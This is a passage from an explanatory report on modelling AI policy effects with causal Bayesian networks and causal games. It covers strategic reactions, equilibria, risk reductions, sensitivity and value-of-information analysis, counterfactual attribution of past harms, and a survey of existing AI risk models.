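- If they don't know, the modeller changes the original variable directly, and everyone keeps the rule they already had.

In a simple job market, the effect of forcing a worker to study can depend on whether the firm knows about it. The worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, can go to university before applying for a job. The only input to the firm's hiring software is whether the worker has a degree. The job is worth 5 to the worker, and studying lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. If the firm doesn't know that the worker was forced to study, it keeps its old hiring rule, and the worker's expected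 payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on how that rule treats graduates. If the firm knew that every worker had to study, it would learn nothing from a degree. With the payoffs in this example, it would do best to hire everybody, and the worker's expected payoff would be 3.5.

For certification, the illustrative figure is 0.86% if developers set their rule for internal use without knowing about the requirement, and 1.65% if they know about it and respond as assumed above. The second figure is normally the relevant one because laws are public. The first would suit something like an unannounced inspection. The policy's start date matters only through its effect on what people know when they choose.

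Sometimes only some participants know about a policy. A government might warn its own companies about new chip inspections but keep the inspections secret from a rival state. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the method to such cases, so that each participant responds only to the changes it can see. They show that a modeller can build any intervention in a causal game from four operations: changing how an original variable gets its value, changing one of the added variables, adding an original variable, and removing one.

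People can't evade a rule they haven't heard of, but Lucas argued that secrecy also makes their reactions harder to predict. When a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out gradually and the modeller can't predict how they will respond. Their reactions are easier to forecast when the government announces a clear rule and people understand it. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence".

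### When the game has several answers

A causal game can have more than one equilibrium, and then an interventional query has more than one answer. Suppose two developers under the compute cap each choose whether to race or be careful. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

Each developer does best by matching its rival's choice to be careful or to race, so there is one equilibrium in which both are careful and another in which both race. If both are careful, neither faces competitive pressure, and the illustrative risk under the cap is 0.74%. If both race, pressure is certain and the risk is 3.28%, slightly higher than the 3.25% without any cap. In a third equilibrium, each developer races with probability one half, and the risk is 2.01%. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium will occur.

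A modeller can report the whole range of outcomes, ask whether a policy helps in every equilibrium, or give each equilibrium a probability. Assigning probabilities produces a single number but can hide how little support that number has. In the insurance model, the share of customers who switch could range from 0% to 72% before the ban, and is either 0% or 43.2% after it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* reports that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points, as the regulator predicted, but it gets that figure by treating all the equilibria as equally likely. Switching goes up for some pairings of an equilibrium before the ban with one after it.

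The range is often the more useful result for AI policy. If a cap works only when developers trust each other to be careful, a government can try to build that trust, for example through inspections whose results both sides see.

The inputs are also hard to produce. A modeller has to estimate what each company and government wants, in units that make a fine comparable with a lead over a rival, and specify how they choose. The method doesn't require perfect rationality, so a modeller can assume that a company settles for any option that is good enough. But this adds another assumption and usually leaves more possible outcomes. Governments are especially hard to describe in this way, since a ministry of defence and a ministry of trade may want opposite things.

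### Adding a reaction by hand

A modeller who can estimate the reaction directly does not need most of this machinery. For certification, the modeller could add a variable called Internal use, with an arrow from Certification and another into Harm. Specialists would then estimate what share of developers would use uncertified systems internally if the rule came into force. If they said half, the illustrative risk would be 1.25%. A critic who thinks the share is 80% can change that number and recalculate the risk.

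The weakness is that the estimate applies to only one version of the policy. If the specialists assumed a $3 million penalty, their answer is of little use for a $150 million one, and the modeller has to ask them again. This is a smaller version of Lucas's problem. The influence diagram can handle the new penalty without new estimates because it represents the reason for the reaction.

A reaction variable is probably the better choice for a single, clearly described rule. It takes less work to build, and an expert's direct guess about behaviour may be no worse than a calculation from guessed utilities. An influence diagram is worth the extra work when a government is choosing the size of a fine or how often to inspect. A full game is worth building when the outcome depends mainly on how rivals respond to each other, as with a treaty on compute.

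Analysts can also calculate, without assigning utilities, how strong a reaction would have to be to cancel the policy's benefit. In the example network, certification remains better than no policy until the laboratory risk passes about 14%, seven times its original value. The compute cap remains better until the probability of pressure passes about 99%. These limits are illustrative and each assumes a single reaction, but developers could react in several ways at once.

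## What can the network say about a policy before it is adopted?

A legislator considering certification or a compute cap will usually want to know whether the policy still helps if another one is already in force, which assumptions could reverse the answer, and whether it would be better to run a trial first. An analyst can work all of this out before anyone adopts the policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculations below leave out the reactions of companies and states. As before, certification stops 85% of unsafe releases, and the cap lowers the probability of an unsafe system under pressure from 0.3 to 0.2. All results from the example network are illustrative.

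### Absolute and relative reductions

The absolute risk reduction is the risk without the policy minus the risk with it. Dividing that by the risk without the policy gives the relative reduction.

- Certification: 3.248% − 0.861% = 2.39 percentage points, or 73%
- Compute cap: 3.248% − 2.264% = 0.98 percentage points, or 30%

Certification therefore prevents one case of serious harm for about every 42 systems that developers build, and the cap one for about every 102.

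The absolute reduction depends heavily on the initial risk. Certification lowers the illustrative risk from 4.92% to 1.25% for developers under pressure, and from 0.74% to 0.28% for those without pressure. The relative reductions are fairly close (75% and 62%), but the absolute reduction is eight times as large under pressure, at 3.67 percentage points against 0.46. Quoting only the relative reduction hides the fact that nearly all the benefit comes from regulating developers in a race.

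*Risk assessment and risk management of violent reoffending among prisoners*, by Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues, describes a real example from forensic medicine, a Bayesian network for people leaving prison. Two clinicians helped to draw the arrows, and the probabilities came from data on 953 prisoners. The next table gives the calculated risk of a violent reconviction within five years for someone with only one of four problems.

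| Treatment | Risk without treatment | Risk with full response | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 42.9% | 24.5% | 18.4 points | 43% |
| Alcohol | 13.9% | 7.9% | 6.0 points | 43% |
| Drugs | 10.3% | 8.2% | 2.1 points | 20% |
| Anger management | 14.4% | 13.8% | 0.6 points | 4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The paper gives relative reductions of 24% for alcohol treatment and 9% for drug treatment, which don't match its risk figures. Psychiatric and alcohol treatment reduce risk by the same proportion, but psychiatric treatment lowers it by three times as many percentage points.

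Constantinou and colleagues repeated the calculation with the other three problems unknown instead of absent, which raised the untreated risks to between 34% and 44%. They concluded that all four treatments had become less effective. This is true of the relative reductions, but in percentage points, three of the four treatments reduced the risk slightly more than before.

### Two policies at once

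If a government adopts both certification and the cap, the certifier stops 85% of a smaller number of unsafe releases:

P(Unsafe and Deployed) = 0.108 × 0.15 = 0.0162

P(Harm) = 0.0162 × 0.2 + (0.16 − 0.0162) × 0.02 = 0.0061

Together, the two policies reduce the illustrative risk by 2.64 percentage points, to 0.61%. Adding their separate effects would give a reduction of 3.37 points, which is more than the original risk. The effects overlap because one policy prevents some unsafe systems from being built, so the certifier doesn't need to stop them.

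| Order (illustration) | First policy removes | Second policy removes |
|---|---|---|
| Certification, then cap | 2.39 points | 0.25 points |
| Cap, then certification | 0.98 points | 1.65 points |

A supporter of the cap can correctly credit it with 0.98 points, and an opponent can correctly credit it with 0.25. Which figure to use depends on the decision still to be made. If certification is already law, the figure for the cap is 0.25. Averaging each policy's effect over the two orders of adoption, which economists call the Shapley value, gives certification 2.02 points and the cap 0.62. This average is a reasonable way to share credit afterwards, but it doesn't help decide whether to add the cap.

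Relative reductions vary less here. The cap cuts the risk by 30% alone and by 29% after certification, so multiplying the original risk by the share that each policy leaves gives almost the right answer (0.60%). This method fails when the policies act on different routes to harm, as certification and the rule on protecting unreleased models do.

In the prisoner network, when all four problems were present, no single treatment reduced the risk meaningfully, because the other three problems kept it high. Anyone who tested the treatments one at a time on such a person would reject them all, so the sensible next step would be to test a combination.

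### Sensitivity analysis and break-even values

Sensitivity analysis means changing one of the model's numbers and recalculating the result. In a Bayesian network, the risk before any observation is a straight-line function of any single probability in its tables, so two calculations determine the whole line.

Let h be the probability that an unsafe system causes serious harm without being released, and let it be the same with and without certification. Then:

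reduction from certification = 0.1326 × (0.2 − h)

The 0.1326 is the proportion of all systems that the certifier stops, and 0.2 is the probability of harm from an unsafe system after release.

| h (illustration) | Risk without certification | Risk with certification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.25% | 0.86% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 3.76% | 2.43% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 4.40% | 4.40% | 0% |

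When h is 0.2, a flawed system is as dangerous in the laboratory as outside it, and keeping it there achieves nothing. This is a break-even value, the point at which an assumption changes the decision. (The earlier break-even value of about 14% was lower because it assumed that certification itself had raised the laboratory risk.)

Break-even values are useful when experts disagree. Two specialists who can't settle whether h is 0.02 or 0.05 may well agree that it is below 0.2. The margin shrinks if the policy is costly. If a government considers the cost of certification as bad as 1.5 points of risk, certification is worth adopting only if h is below about 0.087. With h back at 0.02, it is worth adopting only if the certifier stops at least 53% of unsafe releases.

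Jackson and colleagues suggest also using sensitivity analysis to set intermediate limits that warn people before the overall risk becomes intolerable. In the example network, a government that wanted the risk below 1% would need a certifier that stops at least 80% of unsafe releases. The government could check that rate long before there were enough accidents to estimate the risk from them.

A tornado chart has one horizontal bar for each input. The bar runs from the result at the input's low value to the result at its high value, and the longest bar is at the top. The next table contains the data for two such charts, one for the risk without any policy and one for the effect of certification.

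| Number varied (illustration) | Range | Risk without policy | Points removed by certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a released unsafe system | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.69% to 4.81% | 1.06 to 3.71 |
| Unsafe, under pressure | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.26% to 4.23% | 1.65 to 3.12 |
| Pressure | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.41% to 4.08% | 1.74 to 3.03 |
| Harm from an unsafe system in the laboratory | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3.18% to 3.76% | 2.52 to 1.33 |
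| Share of unsafe releases stopped | 70% to 95% | 3.25% (no change) | 1.97 to 2.67 |

The bar for laboratory risk is less than a fifth as long as the longest bar in the first chart, but nearly half as long in the second. An analyst who wants to compare policies should therefore draw the second chart. In both charts, a bar's length depends partly on how wide a range somebody chose, and changing one number at a time doesn't show what happens when two numbers are wrong together.

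Another kind of tornado chart shows how far the result moves when each state of a variable is entered as an observation. *Causal inference for violence risk management and decision support in forensic psychiatry* (Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues, 2015) used such charts to check an 80-variable network for patients leaving secure psychiatric units. In that network, the risk of violence within six months is 13.7% for the average patient, 31.5% for one with violent thoughts or intentions, and 9.8% for one without them. Clinicians judged whether changes like these were reasonable, since an unreasonable one would suggest a mistake in a probability table or an arrow.

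Comparing predictions this way can reveal odd results. In the prisoner network, high danger levels for aggression and mental illness give a risk of 64%, but adding a high danger level for substance misuse lowers it to 26%. Constantinou and colleagues suggest that this combination may pick out disturbed people who lack the motive or capacity for violence. The drop may also just reflect how few people had that combination.

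### Why the strongest influence may be the wrong target

A chart made by entering observations doesn't measure what a policy would achieve. In the prisoner network, the longest bars are for age, previous violent convictions and the score on a psychopathy checklist, all of which Constantinou and colleagues regard as strong predictors but not underlying causes of violence. These factors help a probation officer decide whom to watch, but a policy can't reduce violence by changing a person's age.

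Even a real cause may be hard to change. Removing competitive pressure completely would lower the illustrative risk by 2.51 points, slightly more than certification does, but no government is likely to manage that. Matching certification would require reducing the probability of pressure from 60% to about 3%. A policy that reduced it to 50% would lower the risk by 0.42 points.

The weaker policy might still be better value for money. If its cost were equivalent to 0.2 points of risk, it would remove about 2.1 points of risk for each point of cost, compared with 1.6 for certification. Certification has the larger net benefit (0.89 points against 0.22), so the choice depends on whether the government can afford certification.

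A textbook chapter, *The Value of Information and Control*, defines the value of controlling a variable as how much the best available plan improves when the decision-maker sets that variable instead of leaving it to chance. Control can make the plan worse if the decision-maker sets the variable without knowing the relevant facts. In the chapter's example, the decision-maker must choose whether to report a possible fire and can check for smoke first. Letting them make or prevent smoke without knowing whether there is a fire lowers the plan's value from −22.6 to −23.2, because smoke is no longer evidence of fire. A safety rule could have the same side effect. If a regulator prescribed the wording of every developer's safety report, the reports would no longer help anyone tell careful developers from careless ones.

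### When is it worth finding out first?

So far certification has worked as modelled. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that it works and an even chance that the certifier stops nothing. The cost is still equivalent to 1.5 points of risk. In percentage points, the expected net benefits are:

- Adopt now: 0.5 × 2.39 − 1.5 = −0.31
- Don't adopt: 0
- Find out first, and adopt only if it works: 0.5 × (2.39 − 1.5) = 0.44

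Certification removes 1.19 points on average, which is less than it costs, so a government that had to decide today should reject it. If the government could first find out whether certification works, the expected net benefit would rise from 0 to 0.44 points. This 0.44-point gain is the value of information, the most the government should pay for a perfectly reliable answer.

The value of information is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore what it learns. It is zero if no possible answer would change the decision. *The Value of Information and Control* also points out that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of an imperfect test. In the illustration, a trial of certification that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth 0.20 points. A trial that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a good result would raise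 the probability that certification works to only 60%, and the government needs at least 63% to justify the cost.

This gives a better guide to research than the length of a bar. In the case where certification definitely works, the last column of the tornado table shows that certification removes more than 1.5 points across the whole range for Pressure. Learning the exact probability of pressure therefore wouldn't change the decision, even though it would greatly change the estimate of the overall risk. The range for laboratory harm does cross 1.5 points, so a study of laboratory accidents might be worth paying for. *Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Hybrid Models Using Dynamic Discretization* (Constantinou et al., 2018) recommends using the value of information to choose which parts of a model to improve.

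A regulator can also use information to learn which case it is dealing with. Suppose inspectors could see which developers are under pressure, and certification had a cost only where the government required it. The government would then require it only for developers under pressure, since certification removes 3.67 points for them and 0.46 for other developers. In the illustration, being able to distinguish the two groups is worth 0.42 points on average.

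Constantinou, Yet, Fenton and colleagues studied this kind of information in *Value of information analysis for interventional and counterfactual Bayesian networks* (2015), using two forensic networks. A clinician or probation officer must decide whether to release someone. They can arrange treatment to lower the risk, and may be able to learn more about the person first. A decision maker who doesn't know that a prisoner misuses drugs or alcohol can't arrange treatment for it (Atlas of Science, *What is the value of missing information when assessing decisions*).

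Across six sets of experiments, the extra information lowered the expected risk of violent reoffending by 11% to 60% in relative terms and changed 0% to 87% of the initial decisions. These results are calculated within the models and assume that the models' probabilities are correct, so they don't show that reoffending would fall by that much in practice. They are still useful because the clinician can skip the assessment where it would change no decision.

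### Which observations would show that the policy is working?

After a government adopts a policy, the analyst keeps the intervention in the network and conditions on what happens next. A value that the policy fixes, such as non-release under a ban, is not evidence about its causes. This rule applies to interventions in general and is described in *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development* (2020). Certification leaves developers some choice, so whether they release a system remains evidence about its safety. Under certification, a system that stays in the laboratory is unsafe with probability 57%, compared with 30% before the policy.

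Suppose the government has adopted certification and the chance that it works is still 50%. The next table compares three things that might happen, assuming that systems are independent of each other and that retests find every flaw.

| Observation (illustration) | Probability if certification works | Probability if it doesn't | Updated probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build 20 systems and no serious harm follows | 84% | 52% | 62% |
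| The certifier receives 20 applications and refuses none | 2.5% | 100% | 2% |
| Inspectors retest 20 released systems and find no flaw | 48% | 1.2% | 98% |

Waiting for accidents is the slowest way to learn whether certification works. Even a hundred systems without serious harm would raise the probability that it works to only 92%, while a single case of harm would lower it to 21%. Retests give an answer much faster because they measure the variable that certification is supposed to change, which is a good reason for the law to require them from the start. Refusals are informative too, but a real certifier also refuses some safe systems, so inspectors would have to retest the refused systems as well.

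The prisoner network also updates slowly. After 1,000 days without a violent reconviction, a person's estimated risk over the next 2,000 days falls from about 28% to 18%, and after another 1,000 days to 13.5%. This assumes that the daily risk stays constant. The drop doesn't show that treatment prevented a reconviction, because someone who was never dangerous would also have had none. To credit the treatment, an analyst has to compare how likely a period without reconviction was with and without treatment.

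Jackson and colleagues warn that updating works only if somebody keeps supplying new evidence, and that both the arrows and the probabilities in a network need regular review. They propose checking whether a network would have predicted each new incident. If retests keep finding no flaws but serious harm keeps happening, neither version of the certification model fits, and the most likely explanation is that the network leaves out a route to harm.

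## Would a past harm have been avoided if the rule had been in force?

Suppose an unsafe AI system has caused serious harm in a country that doesn't require certification, and an inquiry wants to know whether certification would have prevented it. A legislator asks a similar question before voting, but the inquiry is asking about one past case and can use the facts of that case as evidence.

Policy writing often calls any "what if" question counterfactual, including forecasts, which can be phrased that way. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), for example, turns a question about doubling a price into one about what would happen "had the price been twice its current value". The inquiry's question is counterfactual in a stricter sense, because it is retrospective. Retrospective questions are harder to answer than forecasts, because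 even a trial can't show how the patients who took a drug would have done without it.

### Hidden inputs and the three steps

In the example network, an unsafe system causes harm after release with probability 0.2, and nothing in the network explains why one such system does and another doesn't. A structural causal model puts that missing explanation into a hidden input. Yang and Bareinboim define such a model by four things: hidden variables set by factors outside the model, ordinary variables, a function for each ordinary variable, and probabilities for the hidden ones. Each ordinary variable then follows the pattern:

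value = f(parents' values, hidden input)

For Harm, the hidden input could be a random number between 0 and 1. It stands for everything the network leaves out, such as who gets hold of the system. A released unsafe system causes harm if the number is below 0.2, and one that stays in the laboratory causes harm if it is below 0.02. This reproduces the table for Harm exactly.

A retrospective question then takes three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) calls abduction, action and prediction:

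1. Infer the hidden inputs from what happened.
2. Change the function for the variable that the policy affects.
3. Recalculate the outcome with the inferred hidden inputs.

Balke and Pearl illustrate the steps with a firing squad. Bob and the other riflemen fire when their captain signals, and the prisoner dies. They ask whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob hadn't fired. Bob fired, so the captain must have signalled. Changing Bob's action doesn't change the signal, so the others still fire and the prisoner still dies. In a second version, the captain signals release but the prisoner dies anyway. Bob may have fired by accident, or the prisoner may have died of fright, and the answer depends on which is more likely. Most accident inquiries involve this kind of uncertainty.

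The steps don't work on ordinary probability tables. Galhotra and Halpern, in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, explain that Pearl once recommended using them that way and that Beckers later showed this was a mistake. In the example network, learning that harm occurred raises the illustrative probability of pressure from 60% to 91%. If an analyst updates only Pressure, the one variable without parents, and recalculates the rest from the tables, the risk of harm comes out at 4.5%. With no change of policy, it should be 100%, because the harm has already happened.

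### Certification in the twin network

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; written in 1994) combines the actual and imagined worlds in a single network, which researchers call a twin network. Each variable has a copy in each world, and the two copies share the same hidden input. An analyst enters what happened into the actual half, makes the policy change in the imagined half, and reads the answer there. Ordinary Bayesian network software can do the calculation, but someone has to supply the functions first. According to *Interventions and counterfactuals*, the documentation for the statistics package bnlearn, users should convert their network into a structural causal model before building the twin.

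For certification, only Deployed and Harm need a second copy, because Pressure and Unsafe have the same values in both worlds if developers don't react to the rule. The analyst enters Harm = yes in the actual half. The illustrative probability that the system was unsafe and deployed is then:

0.0312 ÷ 0.03248 = 96%

In the other 4% of cases, the harm came from the laboratory, and certification would have changed nothing. If the developer did release the system, the certifier would have stopped it with probability 0.85. The developer would then have kept it in the laboratory, where it might still have caused harm.

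With the random number described above, harm after release means that the number was below 0.2. In a tenth of those cases it was also below 0.02, so the same harm would have followed in the laboratory. The illustrative chance that certification would have avoided the harm is:

0.96 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 73.5%

Another function fits the tables equally well. Suppose a released system causes harm if the number is below 0.2, as before, but a system in the laboratory causes harm if the number is above 0.98. The laboratory risk is still 2%, but a system that would cause harm if released would never cause harm in the laboratory. Every system the certifier stopped would then have been harmless, and the chance of avoidance rises to 0.96 × 0.85, or 81.7%.

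The next table divides unsafe systems by what would happen to each of them in both situations.

| Assumption (illustration) | Harm either way | Harm only if released | Harm only if kept back | No harm either way | Chance that certification would have avoided the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release never prevents harm | 2% | 18% | 0% | 80% | 73.5% |
| The two risks are independent | 0.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
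| The two risks never coincide | 0% | 20% | 2% | 78% | 81.7% |

All three models give the same answer to every interventional query, because they have the same probability tables. Even a trial with millions of systems couldn't distinguish them, since a developer either releases a system or keeps it back and nobody sees the other outcome. Their answers about the past case still differ. The difference here is only eight percentage points, but if the laboratory risk were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the answers would range from 35% to 71%.

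Balke and Pearl make the same point with an example about a party. Bob attends 90% of the time when Ann does and stays away 90% of the time when she doesn't. Tonight both are absent. If Bob breaks this pattern because he is sometimes ill or busy, there is a 90% probability that he would have come had Ann been there. If he breaks it only when he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of what she does, the probability is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he isn't angry.

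Galhotra and Halpern get a single answer by assuming that a variable's outcomes under different parent values are independent, which gives the middle row of the table. They accept that this assumption fails when an unrecorded factor affects both outcomes. Severity is probably such a factor for AI flaws, since a more severe flaw is more dangerous both in the laboratory and outside it. That would make the overlap larger than independence implies, so the range from 73.5% to 80.0% seems more plausible than the values above it.

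### The probability of necessity

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), a paper from 2000, studies the general form of this question. The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some cause, given that both did occur. In the inquiry, the cause is the absence of certification and the outcome is harm.

If nothing affects both the policy and the harm, the probability of necessity (PN) has these bounds:

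- PN is at least 1 − (risk with the rule ÷ risk without it), or zero if that is negative.
- PN is at most (probability of no harm with the rule ÷ risk without it), or one if that is smaller.

The lower bound is the relative risk reduction, which is 73.5% for certification. The network lowers the upper bound from 100% to 81.7% because it rules out cases that certification couldn't have changed, such as harm from the laboratory. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the arrows can tighten the bounds in this way.

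The probability of necessity equals the lower bound if the rule never causes harm that would otherwise not have happened. This assumption can fail, as in the earlier illustration where developers respond to certification by using unsafe systems internally. There, the laboratory risk rises to 0.06 and the overall risk falls by 49%, but if release never prevents harm, the chance that certification would have avoided a given past accident is 57%. The figures differ because certification would also have caused some accidents that did not happen without it, and an inquiry limited to past accidents leaves those out.

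Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure to a product more than doubles the risk. The lower bound explains this practice because, if nothing else distorts the comparison, more than doubling the risk puts the probability of necessity above 50%, which meets the standard of "more probable than not". A smaller increase doesn't prove that the probability is below 50%. For example, the compute cap lowers the illustrative risk by 30%, so the risks with and without the cap only place the probability of necessity between 30% and 100%.

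When something affects both exposure and harm, combining a trial with observational data can help. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who get the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't. The trial alone suggests a probability of necessity of 12.5%. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. At the trial's rate, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The non-users who died account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug.

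As a formula, the lower bound is now:

(overall risk − risk if nobody were exposed) ÷ probability of being both exposed and harmed

In the warning-sign example, being exposed means having no safety standard. With the illustrative numbers, the lower bound is (4.93% − 3.7%) ÷ 2.46%, or 50%, so the standard would have prevented at least half of the past cases in countries without it. Simply comparing countries gives a lower bound of zero, because harm is less common in countries without the standard.

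A product can also help people on average and still have injured a particular person. In Balke and Pearl's fictitious example, an antacid lowers the average risk of ulcers by at least 15 percentage points. Yet among people who received a free sample, took it and developed an ulcer, at least 93% would not have developed one without the antacid.

### How climate scientists attribute a heatwave

Climate scientists face the same question when asked whether greenhouse gas emissions caused a heatwave. They simulate the climate many times with and without the emissions, then compare how often such a heatwave occurs. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, interpret the result as a probability of necessity. This interpretation requires that the climate doesn't determine the emissions, which is true of the simulations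 by design, and that emissions never prevent a heatwave, which they consider physically reasonable for many events.

Their example is the European summer of 2003, when the average temperature was at least 1.6°C above normal. They suppose that such a summer comes once in 125 years with emissions and once in 1,250 years without:

PN = 1 − 0.0008 ÷ 0.008 = 0.9

On these figures, the heatwave would very probably not have happened without the emissions. But Hannart and colleagues picked the two return periods arbitrarily from wide ranges, 100 to 1,000 years with emissions and 350 to 2,500 without. A pair such as 300 and 1,000 years would give 0.7 instead of 0.9, so the result is better read as a demonstration of the method than as a finding about the 2003 heatwave.

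Hannart and colleagues also calculate the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome in a case that had neither. For the heatwave it is only 0.0072, because such a summer is rare even with emissions. They compare this to someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. The victim would not have been hurt if nobody had fired, but such a shot would almost never hit anyone. A judge needs only the probability of necessity, while someone planning future policy needs both probabilities.

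The answer also depends on how the event is defined. If the event is at least one such heatwave in 200 years, both probabilities are about 0.8, assuming a constant risk throughout the period, which Hannart and colleagues call unrealistic. In the example network, certification would have avoided a particular accident with a probability of at least 73.5%. If the event is instead at least one accident among 100 independent systems, the lower bound falls to 40%, because another accident would probably have happened even with certification. An inquiry therefore has to say whether it means this particular accident or any accident like it.

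*Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) extends the approach to long-term change, and *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) still builds on the same two probabilities. Some studies, including work on Hurricane Harvey and the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, use statistical analysis of past observations to estimate what would have happened without emissions. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) argues that this gives weaker evidence of causation because a hidden factor can distort it, but that confidence grows when both methods agree.

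### The "but for" test

Lawyers ask whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Hannart and colleagues equate this test with the probability of necessity and put the threshold at one half in a civil case and close to one in a criminal case.

The test has a well-known weakness when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Under the test, Bob is not responsible for the death in the firing squad example, and neither is any other rifleman, because the others' shots would have been enough. Something similar could happen with AI if two companies released systems with the same flaw and criminals could have used either one. A rule that applied to only one company wouldn't have prevented the crime, even if the criminals used that company's system. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the probability of necessity is too crude for causes that act through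 several stages, and that the analysis has to include the steps in between.

### What an inquiry into an AI accident would need

An inquiry cannot rerun the whole AI industry thousands of times with and without certification, but unlike climate scientists, it may have an exact copy of what failed. If the developer has kept the system, a certifier can test it now, and the inquiry no longer has to rely on an average detection rate of 85%.

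More generally, *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that extra measurements on the cases can narrow the bounds. The next table shows how much each finding would add in the hypothetical accident.

| What the inquiry has established (illustration) | Records needed for the latest finding | Chance that certification would have avoided the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm occurred | A report of the accident | 73.5% to 81.7% |
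| The harm came from the released system | Logs that trace the harm to a particular copy | 76.5% to 85% |
| The certifier would have refused the system | An exact copy of the system and the tests in use at the time | 90% to 100% |
| The system would have been harmless in the laboratory | Access logs, security records and plans for internal use | 100% |

If the findings instead show that the harm came from a stolen laboratory copy, or that the certifier's tests miss the flaw, the chance that the rule would have prevented the harm is zero. Someone should therefore decide, before any accident happens, which records developers must keep, since a company under investigation has little reason to preserve evidence against itself.

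A certifier who knows about the flaw will find it more easily in a retest than one who doesn't, so the inquiry could have the certifier test the system among several others without saying which one caused the accident. The retest should also use the tests that would have been available at the time of release, even if better ones now exist.

Emails and minutes from the release decision may also show whether a refused developer would probably have fixed the flaw, used the system internally, or released a slightly different version a few months later. If the rule had been in force for years, the developer would have known about it from the start and might never have built the flawed system. In the earlier illustration where certification lowers P(Unsafe) under pressure from 0.3 to 0.2, the chance that the harm would have been avoided rises from 73.5% to 81.2%, assuming that certification never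 causes harm.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the hidden circumstances would have been the same with or without the rule. Tian and Pearl consider this reasonable for a machine or a patient's constitution, but less so for an economy where conditions change quickly. If certification had delayed a release by six months, the system would have had different users, attackers and competitors. Records of the actual accident are then a poor guide to what would have happened after the later release, so the inquiry should give a wider range.

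## Which AI risk models have been used to test policies, and what did they find?

Most well-known AI risk models could represent a policy, but few include an estimate of its effect. Meyer's certification figures didn't come from a working model, and the simulations of compute limits mostly estimate delay, not harm. The most detailed networks compare the risk when attackers use AI with the risk when they don't. This changes one variable and recalculates the risk, as a policy test would, but no government can simply stop every attacker from using AI. Estimates for specific safeguards exist for biological risk, but they come from a survey of forecasters, not a network.

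### Diagrams without probabilities

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for a catastrophe that superintelligent AI might cause. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of events that would produce it. Events are joined by AND gates, where all of them must happen, or OR gates, where any one is enough. Barrett and Baum concentrated on an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, and marked points where people could reduce the risk.

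A tree like this shows where a policy would act, but without probabilities it can't show how much the policy would achieve, though its gates are some indication. Suppose an attacker can try two independent ways into a company's network, which work with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. If either is enough, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7, and a rule that completely closes the second way lowers it only to 0.5. If the attacker needed both to work, the chance would be 0.2, and the same rule would lower it to zero.

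The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which published a summary report in 2022, drew a much larger map to show how disagreements about AI depend on one another, such as those over how fast AI might improve itself and which kinds of safety research would help. Its members built the map in software that can hold probabilities so that it could support decisions later. The report describes the structure of the debate but doesn't measure the effect of any policy. Meyer's software is an attempt to automate this kind of work.

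### From a cyberattack to a network

In December 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI published two papers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of the fault tree.) *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how much AI adds to the damage that attackers do.

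The method begins by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The examples in the methodology paper give 560 combinations, far too many to model. The researchers kept only combinations that are realistic, that have happened often or resemble frequent attacks, and in which AI could plausibly make a difference.

Each network then calculates an expected loss in dollars:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × loss per successful attack

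The probability of success comes from a list of steps, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and copying the data out. The steps follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. An attack succeeds only if every step in its network succeeds, so:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 | step 2 succeeded) × …

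As in Carlsmith's chain, the experts fill in only the row in which the earlier steps have succeeded. This is enough to calculate the overall probability, but Murray and colleagues point out that it isn't enough to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another has. Reasoning backwards from a failed attack would require more rows.

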